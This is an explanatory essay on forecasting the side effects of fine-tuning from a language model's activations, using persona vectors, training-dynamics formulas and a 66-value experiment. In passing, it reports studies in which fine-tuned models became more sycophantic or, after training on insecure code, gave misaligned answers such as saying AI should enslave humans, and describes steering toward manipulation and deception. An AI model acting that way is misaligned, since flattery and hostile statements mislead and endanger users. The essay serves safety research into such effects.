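# Do activations from a model's own outputs best predict the effects of fine-tuning?

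## Predicting the effects of fine-tuning from a model's activations

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that already produces fluent text. A developer trains the model on a fairly small set of examples, usually to change one thing, such as its tone, its skill at some task, or the values its answers express. Other things often change as well, so it would help to predict what a given dataset will do to a given model before training starts. One family of methods bases this prediction on activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Anyone using these methods has to choose which model to take activations from and whose text to run through it, and both choices could affect the accuracy of the prediction.

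Fine-tuning can have large side effects. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five chat models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on real conversations after rewriting the replies in a warmer style while trying to preserve their content. The models' error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points across tests of trivia, medical knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, and by 11 points when the user's message stated a mistaken belief. Fine-tuning three of the models on colder rewrites of the same conversations had no comparable effect, so the increase was probably caused by the warmth rather than by fine-tuning itself.

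In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. Before the training it gave none. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples explicitly asked for insecure code.

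Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires both the prompts and the content of the bad answers to lie outside the domain of the training data. The requirement about content matters because some answers are ambiguous. For example, Betley and colleagues used insecure code to train a model that had no prior chat training. The model answered every question with code, and a script that pops up the words "join my cult" could count as either a security hole or misalignment.

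The sure way to learn what a dataset does to a model is to train on it and test the result, but this quickly gets expensive. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied alignment generalization, meaning how training a model on one value changes its adherence to others. They used 66 values from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work. Training four models on one value at a time, by two methods, took 460 runs. Developers train on many values together, though, and the 49 values used with both methods can be combined in about 14 million sets of six, of which the researchers trained on 64.

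A single run also takes a lot of compute when the model is large. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces accounts from the team behind Olmo 3, an open model. The team chose a learning rate for one training stage of the 32-billion-parameter version by running four candidates in parallel for 36 hours, each on 256 GPUs. A measurement that needs only the model before training and a few hundred short responses would take far less compute.

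### Models, activations and kinds of training

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a small model. At every layer, it represents the token as a long list of numbers, a vector called an activation. Most of the work discussed here uses activations from the residual stream. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) defines the residual stream as the vector at a layer's output, formed by adding what the layer computes to its input. An activation depends on both the model's weights and the text so far.

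A pre-trained model is trained only to predict text. When Lambert gives one such model the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it outputs George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Given the same prompt, an instruction-tuned model, which is a pre-trained model trained further to follow requests, outputs Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

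Two kinds of fine-tuning matter for what follows. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the original objective, predicting the next token, but applies it to example responses that the developer wants the model to imitate. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, let

$$g(y)=\log p(y\mid x)-\log p_0(y\mid x)$$

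where $p$ is the probability under the model in training and $p_0$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, so that $g$ measures how much probability the response has gained. With $y_1$ for the preferred response and $y_2$ for the rejected one, DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_1)-g(y_2)\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ governs how far the model may drift from the reference. The loss falls when the preferred response has gained more probability, relative to the reference, than the rejected one has.

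Either kind of training can begin from a pre-trained or an instruction-tuned model. A run's starting model is the exact model the run begins from.

### How to compute a persona vector

To make predictions from activations, a researcher first has to represent traits such as honesty and flattery in a form that lets them be compared. Researchers usually use the persona vector, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. It is the mean activation over responses that show a trait minus the mean over responses that show its opposite. Lambert, Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

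1. Write opposed prompts. For the trait "evil", one prompt tells the model to be cruel and manipulative and another tells it to be harmless. A second language model usually drafts these from a short description of the trait.
2. Have the model respond to the same questions under both prompts. Asked what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, a model under the "evil" prompt might suggest keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, which makes 100 responses per trait. Liu and colleagues collected up to 1,000.
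3. Filter. A judge, again a language model, scores each response from 0 to 100 for whether it shows the intended trait and for whether it is coherent. Only responses that pass on both counts stay in.
4. For each remaining response, record the activation at one layer for every token of the response and take the average. Each response is now a single vector.
5. Average these vectors over the responses that show the trait, average them over the responses that show the opposite, and subtract.

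In symbols, let $\mathbf{r}_1,\dots,\mathbf{r}_n$ be the vectors from step 4, at layer $\ell$, for the $n$ responses that show the trait, and $\mathbf{s}_1,\dots,\mathbf{s}_m$ those for the $m$ responses that show the opposite. The persona vector is

$$\mathbf{v}_\ell=\frac{\mathbf{r}_1+\dots+\mathbf{r}_n}{n}-\frac{\mathbf{s}_1+\dots+\mathbf{s}_m}{m}$$

Both sets answer the same questions in the same language and format, so the subtraction largely cancels what they share and leaves all of their differences. If the cruel answers also happen to be shorter than the kind ones, part of the vector will reflect length.

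The responses that remain after step 3 are the elicitation text. In the standard recipe, the same model writes this text and supplies the activations in step 4, but the calculation doesn't require this. A researcher can save the responses, feed them to a different model, and record that model's activations. The standard recipe fails if the model is too weak to write coherent text that shows the trait, and having a stronger model write the text avoids this problem.

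The formula gives one vector for each layer, and researchers commonly choose among them by steering. Steering means adding the vector to the model's activations while it generates text:

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell\leftarrow\mathbf{h}_\ell+\alpha\,\mathbf{v}_\ell$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. In Lambert's illustration of an "evil" vector, a strength of 0.5 makes the model's advice slightly less ethical, 1.5 leads it to suggest manipulation and deception, and 2.5 produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. Liu and colleagues steered their smaller models at a strength of 1.5, tried every second layer from the tenth upwards, and kept the layer where a judge found the trait expressed most strongly.

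Activations in one model can be much larger than in another, so the same $\alpha$ may be a nudge in one and a shove in the other. Moskvoretskii and colleagues correct for this by scaling the vector to unit length and multiplying it by the typical size of the activations in the model they steer:

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell\leftarrow\mathbf{h}_\ell+c\,\mu_\ell\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_\ell}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_\ell\rVert}$$

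The strength $c$ is then a fraction of the normal activation size $\mu_\ell$, and comparisons across models become fair.

Steering tests whether adding a vector to a model's activations changes its behaviour while the weights stay fixed. It doesn't test whether the vector predicts what training will do to the weights, so a vector could be good for one purpose and poor for the other.

### From vectors to a forecast

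Suppose a researcher has a persona vector for each of many values. The simplest forecast compares them in pairs by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The length of the vectors drops out. If the vectors for two values point in similar directions, the forecast is that training on one will strengthen the other. This is a crude rule in at least one respect. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on frankness might well raise tactlessness more than training on tactlessness raises frankness.

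To score the forecast, the researcher trains the models after all, measures how each value shifted, and checks the two lists against each other. A cosine has no natural conversion into a change in behaviour, so it makes sense to compare only the order. Spearman correlation (ρ) does this. It replaces each list by its ranks and measures how well the rankings agree, from −1 for exactly reversed to 1 for identical. With no ties among $n$ items, and $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of item $i$,

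$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If a forecast ranks four side effects correctly except that it swaps the top two, ρ is 0.8.

As an alternative to persona vectors, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to predict how aligned a model's answers would be after narrow fine-tuning from activations on the test questions alone, before any response existed. They took these activations from both the pre-trained and the instruction-tuned versions of the model. Because this design uses no model-written text, the main choice left is which model to take the activations from.

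### Who wrote the text, and which model reads it

The phrase "on-policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. Lambert records a strict usage, in which data is on-policy only if the current version of the agent generated it, and a looser one among people who train language models on preferences. They include text from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, such as the instruction-tuned version just before preference training, and call text from any other model off-policy. Both usages describe training data. Liu and colleagues apply the phrase to measurement when they write of "on-policy activations", where it covers two choices at once.

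Collecting activations requires choosing a text source, which is the model or person that wrote the text, and an activation source, which is the model that processes the text and produces the activations. Activations are on-policy when the two sources are the same model and off-policy when they differ.

An experiment can vary the source of the text (the model that wrote it) separately from the source of the activations (the model that reads it). In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five instruction-tuned models answer the same 20 prompts, then had each model read all five sets of answers, giving 25 combinations. Changing one source while holding the other fixed isolates the effect of the one that changed. In a further control, they kept the same model and conversation format and only replaced the assistant's turns with ones a different model had written.

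For a single pre-trained model and its instruction-tuned descendant, the grid has four cells.

| | Pre-trained model reads the text | Instruction-tuned model reads the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Pre-trained model wrote the text** | on-policy | off-policy |
| **Instruction-tuned model wrote the text** | off-policy | on-policy |

The two on-policy cells differ from each other in both writer and reader. If one of them predicts better than the other, the reason could be better text, a better reader or both, and the fact that each model reads its own writing cannot be the explanation, because that is true of both cells. The claim that on-policy activations as such are better is a claim about the whole table. Write $Q(w,r)$ for the quality of the forecast with writer $w$ and reader $r$, and P and I for the pre-trained and instruction-tuned models. On average, matching helps if

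$$Q(P,P)+Q(I,I)>Q(P,I)+Q(I,P)$$

In the clearest case, each model's activations best predict the effects of fine-tuning when the model reads its own outputs. If both models' activations predict best on the same text, that text is better material for either one. Testing the inequality requires all four combinations of model and text, and Liu and colleagues tested three.

Activations can be on-policy, meaning the model is reading its own text, and still come from a model other than the one the developer is about to train. Liu and colleagues start their SFT runs from pre-trained models and their DPO runs from the same models after instruction tuning on 19,748 examples, which they filtered to exclude anything that touched on the 66 values. Activations from the pre-trained model reading its own text therefore come from the starting model of the SFT runs but from an ancestor of the starting model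 of the DPO runs. Evidence for using a model's own text is not automatically evidence for using the model about to be trained, or vice versa.

Researchers use "base model" in two senses. For Betley and colleagues and Moskvoretskii and colleagues, it means a pre-trained model with no further training. Elsewhere it means whatever model a fine-tuning run starts from, even if that model has been instruction-tuned. Liu and colleagues appear to use both senses. The four "base models" they list are pre-trained, but they define the effect of training by comparing each fine-tuned model with its "base model", which for the DPO runs should be the instruction-tuned one. "Activations from the base model" can therefore come from either the pre-trained model or the model that fine-tuning started from, and the answer to which activations predict best depends on which is meant.

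A test of this question would compute the persona vectors once for each cell of the table. It would use the same fine-tuning runs, measurements of behaviour after them, traits, questions, filter, number of responses, rule for choosing a layer and similarity measure for every cell. The results would show which cell gives the highest Spearman correlation with the measured changes, and whether that cell depends on the starting model.

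Holding all of that fixed is hard. A pre-trained model does not reliably follow a system prompt, so researchers have to reword the prompts or put them in a template to get usable elicitation text from it. Changing which model writes the text therefore also changes the prompt. The judge may also reject more of one model's responses than the other's, which leaves that model with fewer and perhaps more extreme examples.

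## Why the source of the activations might matter

Liu and colleagues concluded from their comparison that on-policy activations are important, although they had guessed that a model better at following instructions would improve the forecast by writing better elicitation text. Both views are reasonable before seeing any data.

The case for on-policy activations combines three claims. Fine-tuning changes a particular model's weights from their current values. A direction in activation space has a meaning only in the model that computed it. When a model reads text it didn't write, its activations may represent that the text came from elsewhere, along with the content. The first two claims are reasons to take activations from the starting model, but only the third is a reason to have that model read its own writing.

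### What one training step depends on

Suppose a developer takes one small training step on a prompt $x$ with response $y$, and wants to know how the model's predictions on another prompt $x'$ will change. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse this influence step by step. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y)$$

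where $\pi(\cdot\mid x')$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw scores for each possible token, so it captures which way the example pushes those scores. $K$ measures how much a weight change that moves the scores on $x$ also moves the scores on $x'$. $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. All three depend on the model's current weights. Another model has a different $K$, so the same example can have a different effect on it.

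$K$ also explains why activations should tell us anything about training. A model's last matrix $W$ turns the final activation $h(x)$ into scores, $z(x)=W h(x)$. If training changed only $W$, we would have

$$K(x',x)=\big(h(x')\cdot h(x)\big)\,I$$

with $I$ the identity matrix. The influence of one text on another would scale with the dot product of their activations, both computed by the model in training. Fine-tuning usually changes other matrices too, and each contributes a similar term, weighted by how strongly the scores depend on that matrix's output. A persona vector compresses all this into one average difference per value, so the formula motivates the cosine forecast without guaranteeing that it works.

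The formula covers a single small step, and $K$ can change during a run. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found evidence that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable in language models, which is a weaker condition than a fixed $K$. If so, a measurement on the starting model remains informative after many steps.

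Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) give evidence in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the starting model matters. They fine-tuned a "teacher" model to favour some animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained "student" models on the numbers. They measured how much more likely each student was to name the animal than control students, which had trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student began as the same 160-million-parameter Pythia model, 97% of students were more likely to name the animal than every control, and the median rise among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two began with the same random weights but saw their pre-training data in a different order, the figures were 47% and 6.0 points. When both the initial weights and the data order differed, they were 19% and 0.8 points.

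Still, some transfer occurred between every kind of model pair tested, with a rise of up to 61 points among pairs that differed in both respects. The gap was smaller in a second model family, at 9.6 points for the same model and 2.1 to 3.4 for different ones. Number sequences are also unusual training data because they have no visible connection to the trait. A dataset of frank feedback would presumably push most models towards frankness, whichever model wrote it.

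### Directions depend on coordinates

We can rotate every activation in a model by a matrix $R$ without changing the model's outputs, if we adjust the weights so that each layer undoes the rotation before using its input. A persona vector $\mathbf{v}$ then becomes $R\mathbf{v}$. Two models that behave identically can therefore have different vectors for honesty, and adding one model's vector to the other's activations might do nothing useful.

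This is a serious problem for steering, and for any method that measures one model's activations along another model's vector. It's a much smaller problem for the forecast described earlier, which compares pairs of vectors from the same model. Rotations preserve dot products and lengths:

$$(R\mathbf{u})\cdot(R\mathbf{v})=\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

so every cosine survives. Taking vectors from the wrong model harms this forecast only if the two models arrange the values differently relative to each other.

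### Can a model tell that text is foreign?

Instruction-tuned models process their own text differently from other models' text. G. and Lindsey had five of them read their own and each other's answers, and measured the entropy of their next-token predictions, which is lower when a model is more confident. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The difference in entropy between a model's own answers and others' answers was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of entropy) at about 70 billion.

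Pre-trained models didn't show this gap. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it first appeared after SFT, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn of a conversation. After DPO, it also appeared in the user's turn and in plain text. So the argument from foreignness gives little reason to prefer a pre-trained model's own text when that same model processes it.

A model's own text tends to be unsurprising to it, which could explain the lower entropy even if the model doesn't recognise the text as its own. G. and Lindsey found that steering along an internal representation of surprise changes entropy. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found a direction that comes closer to representing authorship. They asked the model whether it had written various texts, and subtracted its mean activation on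 human texts from its mean activation on its own. Adding the resulting vector at the right layer and strength made the model say it had written both its own texts and the human ones, and subtracting the vector made it deny writing either.

That vector comes from a model judging authorship on request, so it may be less active when the model is only reading. When asked about one text at a time, the model was right only 52% to 66% of the time, depending on the dataset, while the pre-trained version stayed close to 50%. When Ackerman and Panickssery cut all texts to the same length, the chat model could barely tell its own writing from that of other chat models, though it could still tell it from human writing. Elicitation text from another chat model might therefore look much less foreign to the model than human writing does.

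### A toy example

Suppose activations have two coordinates, one for a trait such as frankness and one for foreignness. On the model's own text, frank responses have mean $(2,0)$ and evasive ones have mean $(0,0)$. Foreign text adds 3 to the second coordinate.

If another model writes both sets of responses, the means are $(2,3)$ and $(0,3)$. The persona vector is

$$(2,3)-(0,3)=(2,0)$$

which is exactly what the model's own text would have given. The foreignness is large but equal on both sides, so it cancels. If only the frank responses are foreign, the vector is

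$$(2,3)-(0,0)=(2,3)$$

and its cosine with the trait axis is $2/\sqrt{13}\approx0.55$. More than half of its length now comes from who wrote the text.

In the standard recipe, one model writes both sets of responses, so it should be fairly safe to use a model other than the one being fine-tuned. A method that compares training responses with the model's own answers lacks this protection. One example is projection difference, a way of forecasting from training data that a later section covers. The steering experiments discussed later measure how large the gap between reference answers and a model's own answers can be.

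Even a lopsided comparison needn't spoil a ranking. Suppose every value's vector has a trait part of length 2 and the same foreign part of length 3, at right angles to all the trait parts. If the trait parts of two values have cosine $c$, the full vectors have cosine

$$\frac{4c+9}{13}$$

This makes unrelated values look similar, with a cosine of 0.69 instead of 0. But the cosine still rises whenever $c$ rises, so the order of the pairs and the Spearman correlation don't change. The ranking gets worse when the foreign part varies from value to value. Suppose values A and B are unrelated and both have the foreign part, while value C lacks it but is closely related to A, with $c=0.8$. The cosine is then 0.69 for A and B but only 0.44 for A and C, so the forecast wrongly ranks the unrelated pair higher. This could happen if a researcher used a model's own text for most values and a stronger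 writer's text for the difficult ones.

The example assumes that foreignness only adds an offset, but its effect in real models is probably more complicated. G. and Lindsey grouped activations in Llama-3.1-70B by features such as how surprising the latest token was, and averaged the activations in each group. When the instruction-tuned model read web text, its averages pointed in similar directions to the pre-trained model's for seven of eight features, with cosines of 0.33 to 0.74. When it read its own chat responses, the cosines with the pre-trained model were all negative. Giving the same model another model's responses in the same chat format changed the directions nearly as much. Reading its own text seems to rotate some directions in the model rather than only add an offset.

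Subtracting one foreign set from another won't undo a rotation. But if all the trait directions rotated together, as under $R$, the cosines between them would stay the same. G. and Lindsey measured how well the arrangement of their averages was preserved, using a similarity score that ignores rotation and equals 1 for a perfect match. Their appendix reports at least 0.79 for six of the eight features at one layer, but their main text gives scores of 0.2 to 0.5, so it's hard to say how much of the arrangement is preserved. They studied entropy and surprise, and directions for values might behave differently.

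### Changed text and changed weights

Which model generated the text also matters when researchers check what training changed. If each model processes its own answers to the same prompts, the fine-tuned model's activations may differ from the starting model's because the answers changed, because the new weights represent the same answer differently, or for both reasons.

Write $a_0(y)$ for the starting model's mean activation over responses $y$, and $a_1(y)$ for the fine-tuned model's. Let $y_0$ and $y_1$ be the responses that each model writes. Adding and subtracting $a_0(y_1)$ gives

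$$a_1(y_1)-a_0(y_0)=\underbrace{a_0(y_1)-a_0(y_0)}_{\text{changed text, same reader}}+\underbrace{a_1(y_1)-a_0(y_1)}_{\text{changed weights, same text}}$$

One could equally add and subtract $a_1(y_0)$, and the two parts would then come out differently unless the new weights shift both texts by the same amount. The discrepancy is

$$a_1(y_1)+a_0(y_0)-a_0(y_1)-a_1(y_0)$$

which has the same form as the earlier test for whether matching the writer and reader helps a forecast.

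Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) measured both parts in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*. They studied why chat models give reassuring advice to almost everyone, whatever the situation, and how to train them out of it. In one of their methods, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct wrote six replies to each request for advice, three of them with guidance reconstructed from a human's reply. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the reply closest to the human's approach, such as comforting or challenging the person, and compared this with fine-tuning on the human replies.

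They used the Assistant Axis, a direction that represents a chat model's default persona, to test whether training had moved the model away from its usual character. They ran the replies through the original Instruct model, with its weights frozen, and measured its activations along this axis. Replies from the model trained on model-written text had shifted by about −0.06 standard deviations, compared with −0.48 to −0.54 for the models trained on human text. By this measure, training on model-written text had barely affected the model's character.

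The other measurement gave a different answer. Kumar and colleagues had the fine-tuned model read its own replies and compared its activations with Instruct's on the same text. The changed weights alone produced a shift of about −0.63. If the two measurements use the same unit, the total shift is about −0.69, and the changed weights account for roughly nine tenths of it.

The changed-text part is small, which makes sense because Instruct wrote the training replies. The larger shifts for the models trained on human text are harder to interpret. They are computed as Instruct's activations on another model's replies minus its activations on its own replies, which is the lopsided comparison in the toy example. Some of the apparent loss of assistant character could just reflect that Instruct didn't write the other model's replies.

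The −0.63 also needs careful interpretation. Kumar and colleagues, who call these analyses exploratory, point out that a difference between two checkpoints can include a change in the coordinates themselves, and that neither part of the split identifies a cause. A small rotation of the activations could move the model along the Assistant Axis without changing anything it writes. The figure also comes from one fine-tuned checkpoint.

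A forecast can't use either part, because before training there is no fine-tuned model to write new text or read it. But one of Kumar and colleagues' results suggests that the starting model's activations can help predict some of the change in weights. They added labels describing the human's approach to the prompt given to Instruct, and recorded how its activations on a fixed reply changed. This change had a cosine of 0.39 with the changed-weights part for the model trained on the selected replies, and −0.08 for a model fine-tuned only on replies written without guidance. The researchers computed this after training, and the labels weren't the guidance that had produced the training replies, so the result hints at predictability but isn't a successful forecast.

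### The case for foreign text

Models usually train on text that they didn't write. In Liu and colleagues' SFT runs, Qwen-3.6-27B wrote 5,000 examples per value, and four other models trained on them. The DPO pairs came from six existing public datasets. The formula for a training step represents each training example as the model being trained reads it. The formula therefore supports having the starting model read the training text. This simulates training more closely than having the model read its own outputs.

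On this view, a model that trains on another model's writing may partly learn to write like that model, with whatever side effects this brings. A measurement that removed the writing's foreignness would miss those effects, so the foreignness isn't necessarily contamination.

Those who favor using the model's own outputs reply that the formula involves both a training text and a test text. The model may not have written the training text, but developers test it on answers it writes itself, so its own outputs are a natural stand-in for the test text. This is a fair point, although the fine-tuned model's answers may no longer resemble the starting model's.

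Liu and colleagues recomputed their representations of 49 values using the actual DPO training pairs instead of the elicitation text, and compared both versions with the measured effects of DPO on their two smaller models. For persona vectors, the training pairs gave modestly better forecasts, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. For a method based on gradients of the DPO loss, the training pairs gave significantly worse forecasts. This counts against the idea that faithful simulation matters most. It doesn't show that text the model didn't write is worse, because the two kinds of text differ in more than authorship. Liu and colleagues suggest that elicitation text has a sharper contrast between responses that support a value and those that oppose it.

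Contrast is also the reason to worry about the text that a weak model, such as a pre-trained one, writes for itself. If it writes only mildly frank responses, or a judge rejects most of them, the persona vector becomes noisy. Suppose the true difference between the two means has length $t$, and each of the $d$ coordinates has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ across responses. With $n$ responses in each set, the cosine between the measured vector and the true one is about

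$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+2d\sigma^2/n}}$$

With $d=4096$, $\sigma=1$ and 100 responses on each side, a strong writer with $t=10$ gives a cosine of 0.74, and a weak writer with $t=5$ gives 0.48. That loss is comparable to the loss from the lopsided comparison in the toy example, even though the weak model is reading its own text here. With 1,000 responses on each side, the weak writer's cosine rises to 0.87, so collecting more text can compensate for much of the writer's weakness.

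Finally, if models arrange values in similar ways, the choice of reader may not matter much either. A developer could then compute the similarities once, in whichever model is most convenient, and use them for other models. A later section covers the evidence that models' arrangements are similar.

### What each side predicts

If on-policy activations are better in themselves, the text that gives the best predictions should depend on which model reads it. If the explanation is instead that other writers' text is foreign to the model reading it, the advantage of a model's own text should be small in pre-trained models and small chat models, and should grow with size and further training. Replacing the writer of only one set of responses should also harm the predictions far more than replacing the writer of both.

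The claim about weights separately implies that the best reader should be whichever model fine-tuning starts from. In Liu and colleagues' design, that is the pre-trained model for the SFT runs and its instruction-tuned version for the DPO runs.

If the quality of the text matters more than which model wrote it, the set of responses with the clearest contrast should give the best predictions for both models that read them. Matching the models that wrote the responses on the number of usable responses and on the judge's scores should remove most of the difference between them. If models also share the geometry of their activations, having a different model read the same text should make little difference.

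A pre-trained model's activations might predict the effects of fine-tuning better when they come from its own clumsy responses than when they come from those of its instruction-tuned descendant. The foreignness of the descendant's text wouldn't explain this well, since pre-trained models show little sign of detecting it, and neither would writing quality, since the descendant writes better.

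## An experiment on 66 values: how well activations predict

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues tested how well activations predict the effects of fine-tuning, and kept the source of the activations fixed. All the persona vectors are on-policy and come from four pre-trained models. The researchers compared these vectors with other ways of representing a value, and checked them all against the actual effects of training.

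### Choosing the values

The researchers started from a public list of 211 tenets that others had extracted from Anthropic's constitution. They used a language model to check whether each tenet described a single behaviour, whether one response was enough to reveal that behaviour, and whether an ordinary model would be willing to write a response that violated the tenet. This left 106 tenets. The researchers then removed four that were too specific to Claude or Anthropic and three whose violations were still too hard to generate. Removing near-duplicates brought the list to 66.

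The third criterion rules out the values whose violation would do the most damage. A model told to help with a biological weapon usually refuses, so there are no opposing responses to build a persona vector from. The 66 values are milder ones, such as avoiding padding, giving practical information to people who intend to take risks anyway, and staying composed under harsh criticism.

Some of the 66 values are nearly the same, such as two about users who rely on the model too much. Others are in tension. One is to raise concerns and ask necessary questions before starting a task, while another is to get on with a clear request instead of asking about obvious details. A good forecast should distinguish these two kinds of pair, even though the values in each pair share a topic.

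### Training on one value at a time

The four pre-trained models were Olmo-3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Qwen-3 with 8 and 30 billion. The larger Qwen model, Qwen-3-30B-A3B, uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

For SFT, Qwen-3.6-27B generated 100 kinds of conversation in which each of the 66 values would matter, and wrote user messages for each kind. It then answered the messages under a system prompt that put the value above everything else, including the user's requests. Filtering left 5,000 examples per value. Each SFT run started from a pre-trained model and trained on its examples for one epoch.

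For DPO, the researchers used 334,610 existing pairs of responses. For each value, they had Qwen-3.6-27B estimate how likely a judge who cared about that value would be to prefer each response. They counted a pair as relevant to a value if the two probabilities differed by at least 0.5, and 275,377 pairs were relevant to at least one value. Because many pairs were relevant to several, the researchers used an optimisation program to assign each pair to at most one value, favouring the clearest preferences. They used 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values, and the other 17 values had only SFT runs. The DPO runs started from the instruction-tuned versions described earlier.

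The two kinds of run therefore differ in much more than the loss. The SFT responses strongly express one value. The DPO pairs came from datasets built for other purposes, so the preferred response may also be longer, clearer or more polite than the rejected one. Because SFT began from a pre-trained model, each SFT run taught the model to behave like an assistant as well as to follow the target value. Learning to behave like an assistant could shift adherence to many values in the same way in every SFT run.

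### Scoring the side effects

To measure the results, Liu and colleagues used ConflictScope, a pipeline from their earlier work that generates situations in which two values conflict. In one situation, a user in Charlotte has just seen the first frost warning and wants a plain yes or no on whether to prune some roses. A confident answer would be direct, as the user asked, while a more careful one would admit that the right choice depends on local conditions. A judge, again Qwen-3.6-27B, decides which value the model's response favours.

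The final set has 11,188 scenarios, an average of 339 for each value and about five for each pair of values. The researchers first had to fix 1,240 cases in which the simulated user's message contained a stray refusal, because the model writing the user's essay or email had declined to write it. They replaced 952 of these messages and dropped the rest.

A model's adherence to a value is its average score, from 0 to 1, over the scenarios involving that value. Let $a$ be the adherence before training and $a'$ the adherence after training on some other value. The side effect is

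$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex]\dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

so it measures how far adherence moved as a fraction of how far it could have moved in that direction. If adherence rises from 0.60 to 0.70, it has covered 0.10 of a possible 0.40 and scores 0.25. If it falls from 0.60 to 0.45, it has lost 0.15 of a possible 0.60 and scores −0.25.

The original ConflictScope score always divides by $1-a$, which exaggerates falls when a model starts near the top. A fall from 0.95 to 0.60 would score −7, compared with −0.37 under the new formula. On the DPO runs of Qwen-3-8B, the original score produced a cell of −6.20, while the lowest cell under the new formula is −0.79. The choice of formula hardly affects a rank correlation, since the two versions of the matrix have a Spearman correlation of 0.98.

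Each combination of model and training method yields a matrix with 49 rows, one for each value trained on, and 66 columns, one for each value tested. The 3,185 cells where the trained and tested values differ are side effects. Across the eight combinations, training raised the intended value by an average of 26% to 42% of the possible distance. In the DPO runs of Qwen-3-8B, the intended effect averaged 0.33 and the side effects averaged 0.18 in size, more than half as large.

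Every scenario makes two values compete, and a gain for one is a loss for the other, so the matrix records changes in a model's priorities. Training that improved a model on all 66 values at once would mostly not show up in it. Qwen-3.6-27B wrote the SFT data, labelled the DPO pairs, wrote the scenarios and judged the answers, so if it misreads a value, the same mistake enters both training and testing. This overlap gives the persona vectors no obvious advantage, because Google's Gemini models wrote the prompts and filtered the responses used to build them.

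### Five ways to represent a value

Liu and colleagues compared five representations. In each case the forecast for a pair of values is the cosine similarity of their two vectors.

| Representation | Text behind it | What processes the text | The vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description embedding | the one-sentence definition of the value | a text-embedding model | the embedding of the definition |
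| Behaviour embedding | responses that support or oppose the value | a text-embedding model | the difference between the two sets' embeddings |
| Weight difference | responses that support or oppose the value | copies of the language model in training | the difference between the resulting weights |
| Persona vector | responses that support or oppose the value | the language model | the difference in mean activation |
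| Gradient direction | responses that support or oppose the value | the language model | the direction in which the training loss pushes the activations |

A text-embedding model turns passages with similar meanings into similar vectors. Description embeddings take the least compute of the five because they don't require generating any responses. Weight differences take the most because they require training for every value, which removes much of the reason for forecasting.

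The comparison with behaviour embeddings is the most relevant to which model should supply the activations. Behaviour embeddings use the same kind of text as persona vectors but are computed with an unrelated model. If they predicted as well as persona vectors, there would be little reason to prefer the model's own activations. Liu and colleagues found that persona vectors and gradient directions performed best, so the model's own activations had an advantage over the embeddings. But an embedding model has a different training objective from a language model, and usually a different size, so this result doesn't show that activations from another language model would predict less well.

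A separate test measured how well each representation sorts the 66 values into groups, and the results were closer. The score compares the tightness and separation of these groups with those of random groups of the same sizes. With one common clustering method, persona vectors scored 25.5 on average, behaviour embeddings 24.5 and description embeddings 11.8. With another, behaviour embeddings scored 18.5 and persona vectors 14.1. By this measure, using actual responses instead of definitions changed the score much more than switching the model that processed the responses. This is weaker evidence than a forecast, because tight, well-separated groups can still be the wrong ones.

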